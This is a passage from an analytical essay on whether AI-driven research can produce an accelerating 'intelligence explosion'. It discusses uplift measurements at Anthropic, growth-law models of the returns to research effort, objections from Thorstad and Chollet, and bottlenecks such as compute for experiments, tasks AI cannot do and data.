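Cotra's calculation assumes that the compute for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is probably wrong. METR had ruled out growth in the compute Anthropic uses to train its models, but experiments also use compute, and a company has good reason to buy more when its researchers speed up. If AI lets them prepare twice as many experiments, they need about twice as much compute to run them.

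Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's version of the formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Doubling research compute as well multiplies this by 2^0.45, or 1.37, so progress is twice as fast overall. Going by the exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

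The same reasoning would lower Cotra's estimate. If research compute grew in proportion to the uplift, Anthropic could double or triple the rate of efficiency gains with only a twofold or threefold uplift.

The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, and has no figures for what Anthropic actually did. To get more research compute, a company has to buy chips or take them from training and paying customers, which could quickly get expensive. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, AI's share would be back at 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled the amount it used.

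A formula that gave labour a much larger exponent, such as 0.9, would also restore most of the credit to AI. Tadepalli finds this unlikely because AI companies spend more on research compute than on research staff. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula, a company that spends efficiently divides its budget between the inputs in proportion to their exponents, so an exponent of 0.9 would imply spending nine times as much on staff as on compute.

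METR's team saw internal figures on compute and may have had good reasons for crediting AI with so much, but Anthropic removed those reasons, among other things. On the public evidence, AI's share could plausibly be from a little under half to about four-fifths.

Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had given its researchers more to test, none of this speed-up would have happened without AI, and METR could fairly credit AI with all of it. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for predicting what comes next. A company can copy a model at almost no cost, but it has to keep paying for chips, so a speed-up that depends on them isn't self-sustaining. Tadepalli also concludes that regulators could slow AI development by restricting research compute.

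### Why researchers' own estimates mislead

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to the calculated figure of ten. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

The classic evidence is METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

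The trial tested the AI of early 2025, which was much weaker than today's, with programmers who knew their projects very well and so had the least to gain from help. That makes it a poor guide to how useful AI is now. It still matters that the programmers, who had just done the work, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Perhaps they mistook less effort for less time, since reading a model's code is easier than writing one's own, though not necessarily quicker.

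METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and described the new data in its February 2026 progress report. Programmers from the first trial worked about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. As AI gets more useful, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it, so simply comparing work with and without AI stops giving reliable results.

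Surveys avoid this problem, but respondents again have to judge their own speed, which is difficult. The answers also depend on the question. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought that AI made them work three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Someone can honestly give both answers. Suppose a researcher used to make one chart of each experiment, and AI now makes ten in the same time. The charts are made ten times as fast, but nine of the ten may not be worth much.

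The same people estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. This is a reason to treat the higher figures with suspicion, though the two results don't contradict each other, because the groups and the questions differ. METR's own staff, who know the trial best, gave the lowest estimates.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt says this would most naturally mean that Anthropic gains as much from Mythos as it would if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought an uplift of this size very unlikely at the time, and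 said that believing it would have made him expect powerful AI much sooner.

Unreliable self-reports can understate AI's usefulness as well as overstate it. In its February risk report, Anthropic used a smaller survey to argue that its models weren't close to automating research. METR (2026) similarly replied that the results were little use as evidence either way, since the sample was small, the answer options were crude and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

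Researchers' output gives an indirect estimate of uplift. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa put this figure into several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful when a model can write lines so easily. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

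Because too few people are willing to work without AI, METR has since compared two models with each other instead. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant eight hours of working time to make the same training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed only about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

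This was a pilot with one task, which had an obvious score. It doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But it measures performance instead of opinion, and a gain of 1.8 times between two models released within months of each other is large.

### How AI can be a poor researcher and still speed up research

Suppose a research project takes ten days. A researcher spends two days choosing the question, designing the experiments and interpreting the results, and eight writing code and running the experiments. If AI does those eight days' work in one, the project takes three days, so research goes 3.3 times as fast. The AI only has to do the engineering for this speedup, without any judgement about research, and the agents that wrote the rejected papers could do the engineering without help.

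The two tests of open-ended research also differed from how research is done at Anthropic. Kirgis and colleagues gave the AI a whole project and waited six days. A researcher who uses AI at work can check the output every hour, throw away a bad dataset and suggest a better idea. A competent person would quickly notice most of the failures listed for that test. Steady progress also doesn't require the kind of invention that Epoch AI asked for, because a company can make a lot of progress by finding many small improvements.

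The same arithmetic makes an uplift of ten hard to believe. Even if AI did the eight days of engineering instantly, the project would still take two days, an uplift of only five. An uplift of ten is possible only if the work that people still do at the old speed takes no more than a tenth of the project's original time.

AI might get round this limit in two ways. It can speed up some of the thinking, for instance by criticising a plan, and the AI reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did find many of the real problems. Running many experiments can also stand in for judgement. A researcher who can try ten ideas at once doesn't need to know beforehand which one is best, and according to Barlark, one Anthropic employee told METR that people now do roughly this. Another reported that they were now limited only by ideas and compute, not by code. But more experiments need more compute,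 so Tadepalli's objection applies here too.

METR found that AI speeds up AI research. But Chan and Huamani report that METR also concluded AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen significant "signs of life" that this could soon change.

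## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could do this kind of work alone, machine intelligence would increase rapidly. In a passage quoted in David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Good imagines a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

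Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His argument shows that the machine would be a better designer than we are, but it doesn't account for how hard the next improvement would be to find. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the last, but the next improvement takes three times as much research. Each generation then takes one and a half times as long to arrive as the one before, so progress slows down even though every machine is better than its designer.

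A post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, compares machine design with chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If the two are similar, and the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence would grow barely faster than in a straight line. The writer finds this very plausible but says nobody can know for sure.

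### The growth law

Economists who study innovation have a standard formula for this. Let A be software efficiency (how much a developer can get from a given amount of compute) and let E be research effort. Leaving out a constant, the formula is

rate of improvement = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because researchers duplicate one another's work and can't do everything in parallel. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.3 times as long as the last (2^0.4).

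Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company gets no more chips. Each time efficiency, A, doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E doubles too. Research gets 2^λ times faster, but the next doubling gets 2^β times harder. If λ is larger than β, the next doubling takes less time than the last.

Researchers call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency and therefore the automated workforce, so progress accelerates. When r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. When r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before.

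Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months and λ is 0.6:

| β | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 10 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, including the one where progress accelerates, so diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough to outweigh the growing workforce.

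The loop is still useful when it fades. With β at 0.8, the ten doublings would take 172 years if the research staff never grew. With automated researchers they take ten years, even though the process slows down throughout.

The growth in the first row can't continue for ever. Its doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 46 months. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the formula leaves out the time it takes to get from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time falls rapidly towards zero.

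### What the history of AI research suggests

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, and compared its growth with how quickly algorithms had improved. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. An earlier study, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

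The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values at which the loop would fade.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort, because ideas move between fields. Modern language models use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of the network. That idea draws heavily on work in computer vision, which a count of papers about language misses. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count might raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so the same progress would have come from a smaller increase in effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model can also err in the other direction, overstating the case for runaway growth if progress elsewhere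 in software is driving progress in the field.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using figures from OpenAI since late 2022. Each year, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort because that is roughly its share of the research budget. The resulting estimate of r is about 0.96, just below the threshold for an explosion.

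A more serious problem is that all these estimates come from years in which companies were buying many more chips, but the software loop is supposed to run on a fixed number. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, extra researchers without extra chips bring only a third of the return. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then falls to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the loop fades. Ho and Whitfill don't treat this as the final answer, because nobody knows how well researchers could manage with less compute. They would rather see experiments, such as giving randomly chosen research teams different compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

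### How soon progress could be ten times as fast

GovAI calculated what Ho and Whitfill's main estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. GovAI starts from an estimate that training efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

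This timing is less certain than the estimate of r. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between them. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call exponents like this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is more reliable than λ or β alone.

If r stays the same but λ is a more ordinary 0.6, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. Progress then becomes ten times as fast after about three years, or about twenty doublings. By that point the software is about a million times as efficient as at the start, compared with a few hundred times in GovAI's version.

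Software may have limited room for improvement. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* assumes that, after full automation, efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching effective limits. At the low end, software would reach those limits at about the time progress became ten times as fast. GovAI accepts that r must eventually fall below 1, because physics limits what any computer can do.

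### How strong the loop is today

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues asked whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself now, while people still do much of the research. They looked for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips.

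They break the loop into three links:

1. More research effort makes software more efficient. In the data they use, research effort and efficiency both roughly tripled each year, so one doubling of effort goes with one doubling of efficiency.
2. More efficient software makes models more capable. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. More capable models add to research effort. This is the link that nobody has measured properly.

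The loop keeps going only if the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency double research effort, which means each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. It was unclear then whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had roughly quadrupled their output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09).

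Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high for the whole period, since the fourfold figure comes from people judging their own productivity. That figure also refers to a different model, Mythos Preview, so the comparison with Opus 4.8 is loose. Researchers' labour is only one input to research, so a fourfold gain in what people get done would mean a smaller gain in research overall.

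On the other hand, the help from each new model has been growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the past two years can therefore be well below the threshold even when the latest models are close to it.

The 15% threshold isn't firm either. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, but the economists also cite an estimate that all software improvements together raise it tenfold each year. If that estimate is right and the other figures stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The threshold could also be higher than 15% if research effort is now growing much faster than it used to, because companies would then be getting less efficiency from each unit of effort. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

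### Why the two results don't conflict

GovAI's calculation suggests that AI research could speed up dramatically, while Cunningham and colleagues find a self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself. Both can be right because they describe different situations.

GovAI assumes that AI does all the research, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort because the same chips can run 1% more AI researchers. At today's estimated 9% a point, the same gain adds only about 0.56%. Most of the benefit of a better model is lost because people still do part of the work at their old speed. As AI takes over more of the research, the 0.56 should rise towards 1, and whether the loop sustains itself will come to depend on r.

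Full automation still wouldn't guarantee an explosion. In the economists' figures, effort and efficiency grow at the same rate, which implies that r is about 1. A fully automated laboratory would then be on the dividing line between self-improvement that speeds up and self-improvement that fades.

The loop could also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others, and some parts have little room for improvement. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no AI can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Once AI has used up the improvements it can make to some parts, the acceleration ends unless it has learned to improve the rest. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

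The acceleration might also stay narrow. Self-improvement requires only the abilities that help with AI research, many of which involve work a computer can check. Models might improve explosively at optimising code and proving theorems while their judgement in business or medicine improved at its usual pace. Discoveries from the narrow work could speed up progress in other areas, for instance if an AI found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, but this isn't guaranteed.

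Revenue creates another feedback loop. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. This is already happening at individual companies, and it could keep progress accelerating when software improvements alone couldn't. It is likely to be slower than the software loop because chips and data centres take time to build.

### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

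Naam illustrates his case with the economists' model but reaches a gloomier conclusion. The 9% figure is a little over half of the 15% required, but Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. With a 15% threshold, his estimate would mean that each point now adds only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity. Over 16 points, AI would have made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

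That was a reasonable view in September. In METR's survey in the spring, technical workers thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and people tend to overrate what AI does for them. Naam adds that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially growing resources. If so, some of the benefit of better AI goes into preventing a slowdown, leaving less to speed up progress. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

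METR's later assessment found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, which contradicts the last of these points, at least for well-specified tasks at one company. How this changes the estimate of five to ten depends on what caused the speed-up. If Cotra is right that AI has made efficiency improve two to three times as fast, each of the 16 points added between 4% and 7%, and the loop is roughly two to four times too weak. If Tadepalli is right that much of the speed-up came from extra compute for experiments, AI might have raised research productivity by a factor of only about 1.5. That is about 2.6% a point, which would make the loop about six times too weak, within Naam's range.

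These conversions are rough. Anthropic's newest models have presumably gained more than 16 points since early 2025, which would lower all the figures. But the most recent points have probably helped more than the earlier ones. If all of Cotra's gain came from the last eight points, each of them added between 9% and 15%, which would put the loop at or just below the threshold.

The METR result can't settle the matter, because the speed of progress is different from the strength of the loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains the difference with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

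R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, and χ is the share of this benefit that remains after testing, review and the other steps between a research result and a better model. The remaining term, σ, is how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose an improvement makes research 10% more productive, 60% of this benefit reaches the next model, and the next improvement is 8% harder to find. R is then 0.6 × 10 / 8, or 0.75, and the effect of the improvement fades over later generations. If 90% of the benefit reached the next model, R would be about 1.1 and the effect would grow.

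Hiring more staff or buying more chips speeds up progress in Burtsev's basic model, but it doesn't change R. A rich company can therefore improve its models very quickly even if its loop is too weak to sustain itself. Conversely, a loop whose R has just passed 1 amplifies improvements so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

Burtsev also shows that the industry as a whole can have an R above 1 even when every company in it is below 1, so studying a single company may be misleading. Companies copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and use some of the same tools. An improvement at one company can therefore speed up research at a second, whose results then help the first.

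### Whether good ideas will run out

Thorstad, whose paper appeared before most of these estimates, denies that the loop would produce anything like what Good expected. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could reach human-level intelligence, but disputes that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim that requires correspondingly strong evidence from its defenders.

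His central objection is that good ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are found first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Replacing the researchers with machines wouldn't help, he argues, because the difficulty lies in the problem, not in the researchers.

This is right, but the growth law already accounts for it through β. Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows why it isn't decisive. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which makes 21 or 22 doublings. Sustaining that pace required about an eighteenfold increase in research effort, or a little over four doublings. Research became far less productive, but each doubling of effort still went with about five doublings of transistor count, which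 corresponds to an r of about 5. The effort includes equipment as well as people, so r for people alone would be lower. Even so, a self-improving loop could have accelerated in one of the best-known cases of diminishing returns, if chips had been able to design and manufacture their successors unaided.

Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says that fast growth needn't last. In 1960 a well-known model of world population implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed, and demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion. Similarly, an r above 1 today would not prove that r will stay above 1 through many generations of AI. Thorstad criticises Chalmers on these grounds. Chalmers had argued that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and cited the difference between Turing and an average person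 as evidence. Thorstad points out that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries.

How much diminishing returns matter depends on the size of the intelligence explosion. Thorstad accepts that they might not seriously obstruct research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. Compressing several years of AI progress into one requires the acceleration to last perhaps ten or twenty doublings of efficiency. Building AI that surpasses people by as much as people surpass mice might take many more.

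He also objects that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear growth in performance. The transistor count of the best chips rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, the programs' ratings rose linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

Steady gains on a capability scale can represent exponential growth. In chess ratings, for example, each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. The Epoch Capabilities Index behaves similarly, since each doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points. On such a scale, the loop can still accelerate if each point raises research productivity by a large enough percentage. If each point adds only a fixed amount of productivity, as CITP's logarithm roughly implies, Thorstad is right and the loop fades. The evidence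 so far shows the percentage rising, but it covers only a few generations of models.

### Chollet's objections

François Chollet, who later designed the ARC tests, tried to show with a simulation that self-improvement must stall. The first version, in *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), has a field of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, all able to put in the same total effort, and each chooses the remaining discoveries that add up to the most importance within that limit. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

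Chollet concluded that discoveries become exponentially less important as a field ages. If so, an AI that improves itself will get faster with each discovery, but by so much less each time that its total speed-up approaches a limit. Its rate of progress then falls towards zero.

The numbers don't support such a steep decline. In an exponential decline, the score would fall by the same percentage each time, but it falls by 61% and then by 21%. The results are closer to what we would see if total importance grew with the square root of total effort, which would give the second researcher 332 points and the third 255. In that case, returns would diminish, but total importance would keep growing until the discoveries ran out.

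Discoveries run out in the simulation because Chollet gave it a fixed supply. He acknowledges that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain, and that new fields add to the supply, though he expects new fields to get harder to find too. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much is left to discover about intelligence, which we can't learn from a simulation with made-up numbers.

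In 2017 Chollet added a more philosophical objection, that general intelligence doesn't exist. He argued that minds are specialized, as an octopus's is for living as an octopus. He cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligent AI, points out that this average covers every conceivable world, including ones where the past has no connection with the future. Our world has patterns, and some methods can find many more of them than others.

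MIRI illustrates degrees of generality with a biased coin. One program always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect if the coin has that bias and bad otherwise. A second program counts M heads and N tails and gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After a few hundred tosses it does almost as well as the first program on that coin, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person can do better still if the results repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, because a person can notice the pattern and the counting program can't detect it. None of the three is good at every problem, but each is more general than the one before, and the argument for self-improvement requires only that kind of generality.

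In the summary that *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes, Chollet also argues that human intelligence is "largely externalized", or stored mostly outside the brain, and that our surroundings now limit it. On this view, a cleverer brain wouldn't get far without a civilisation to match. MIRI replies with the case of Go, which people had learned a huge amount about over many generations. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge, yet it surpassed every human player after three days of games against itself. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without inherited knowledge, but Go has exact rules and can be played entirely inside a computer, so the example doesn't show how often.

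Chollet says in the AI Podcast's interview *François Chollet* that recursive self-improvement is real but doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar case about today's AI companies, arguing that a runaway loop requires models to keep producing better models, with each gain bigger than the last and no loss of efficiency along the way. It predicts enough friction to keep progress over the next few years closer to a straight line than an exponential curve, though still disruptive enough to destabilise society.

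## What could hold the loop back

Even if good ideas don't run out too quickly, a shortage of computing power, data or time could hold self-improvement back, and so could any research work that proves hard to automate. Some of these limits could stop the acceleration, leaving AI to improve at a steady or falling rate, while others would only slow the acceleration or confine it to fewer areas.

| What runs short | Effect on a loop that runs on a fixed number of chips |
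|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Could stop the acceleration if useful experiments have to be nearly as big as the largest training runs |
| Tasks that AI can do | Could stop it unless AI keeps taking over more of the research |
| Data | More likely to confine it to subjects where a computer can check the answers |
| Time | Probably limits its speed |
| Good measures of progress | Could produce models that score well without being more useful |
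| New chips, power and money | No direct effect, but they decide how far a company can relieve the other shortages |

### Compute for experiments

A company that fully automated its research would have plenty of researchers. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that one researcher's daily work takes about 500,000, so the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. The figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

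All these researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. This may not matter much if extra thought can replace experiments, for instance by weeding out bad ideas before anyone tests them. But if only a test can show which ideas work, adding researchers would only lengthen the wait for chips.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard formula for research effort is

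F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra used. Here is how much research effort grows if labour increases and compute stays the same:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
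| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

In the bottom row, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the research effort. Ideas would keep getting harder to find while the effort hardly grew, so the loop would fade.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Their estimate, 2.58, means that a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halved relative to wages. On this evidence, compute and labor are strong substitutes, and a shortage of compute wouldn't prevent an explosion.

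The answer reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute for research. It can run ten such experiments when its largest training run takes ten units, but only one when the run takes 100. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. Yet the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. A growing share suggests that an input is replacing others if it is getting cheaper, but that a company can't do without it if it is getting more expensive.

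This method gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu think this unlikely, since human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

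The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. They consist of only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research to training compute, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant. But if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because it effectively assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first estimate isn't very secure either, since it fell to 0.89, just within the range for complements, when Whitfill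 and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. The improvements Karpathy's agent found on a small model carried over to a larger one, but the method Anthropic's agents found didn't transfer cleanly. If AI gets better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, researchers will be able to run more useful experiments on the same chips. GovAI notes that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, but considers the evidence on this limit mixed.

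### Tasks that AI can't do

The usual growth models assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls this implausible, because it would mean that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

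Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do some of them, and people have to do the rest. Better AI can help by taking over more tasks (capability) or by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already does (efficiency). An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

Suppose AI gets cheaper to run but learns no new tasks. The company can have as much AI labour as it likes, but its people still have to do everything else. The most research it can do is

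L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ now measures how well extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. If AI can do 80% of the tasks and no task can make up for another (σ = 0), the limit is five times what people could do alone. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, it is about 62 times. Either way there is a limit, and only taking over more tasks can raise it.

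If AI learns new tasks but still takes as much computing power to run, the same chips have to cover more of the research, so each task gets less AI labour. Past a certain point, people would have to go back to doing some tasks that AI could do, because the chips couldn't run enough AI for all of them.

Tadepalli calculates one return for improvements in efficiency and another for improvements in capability. As with r, a return above 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the result. The result is the supply of AI labour for efficiency, and the limit in the formula for capability.

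| | Efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of the return | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Share of simulations in which it exceeds 1 | 56% | 85% |

The efficiency estimate compares two growth rates. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. The estimate assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the work people still do.

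Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and 49% of the simulations ended in an explosion. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

The simulations are more useful for showing that the most important measurement is how fast AI becomes more efficient. Estimates range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

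The high return for capability is less reassuring than it looks, because long tasks aren't necessarily hard. A researcher may take an hour to decide that a project is failing, yet the agents that wrote the rejected NeurIPS papers could do days of engineering without making that decision. If the last tasks left to people are short but need judgement, agents with longer time horizons may not automate them as quickly as the model assumes.

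The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so the share of explosions would probably be lower if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right. On the other hand, the model assumes that humans always keep some tasks, a limit that would disappear if AI could do everything.

The remaining human work also matters in other economic models, but it is not necessarily decisive. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones makes the effect of AI on any field depend on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. GovAI cites a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which AI automates both software and hardware research, and fast enough automation can trigger an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

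### Data

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and developers can't increase the supply at will. GovAI cites a projection by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write good examples for a model that is already better than they are.

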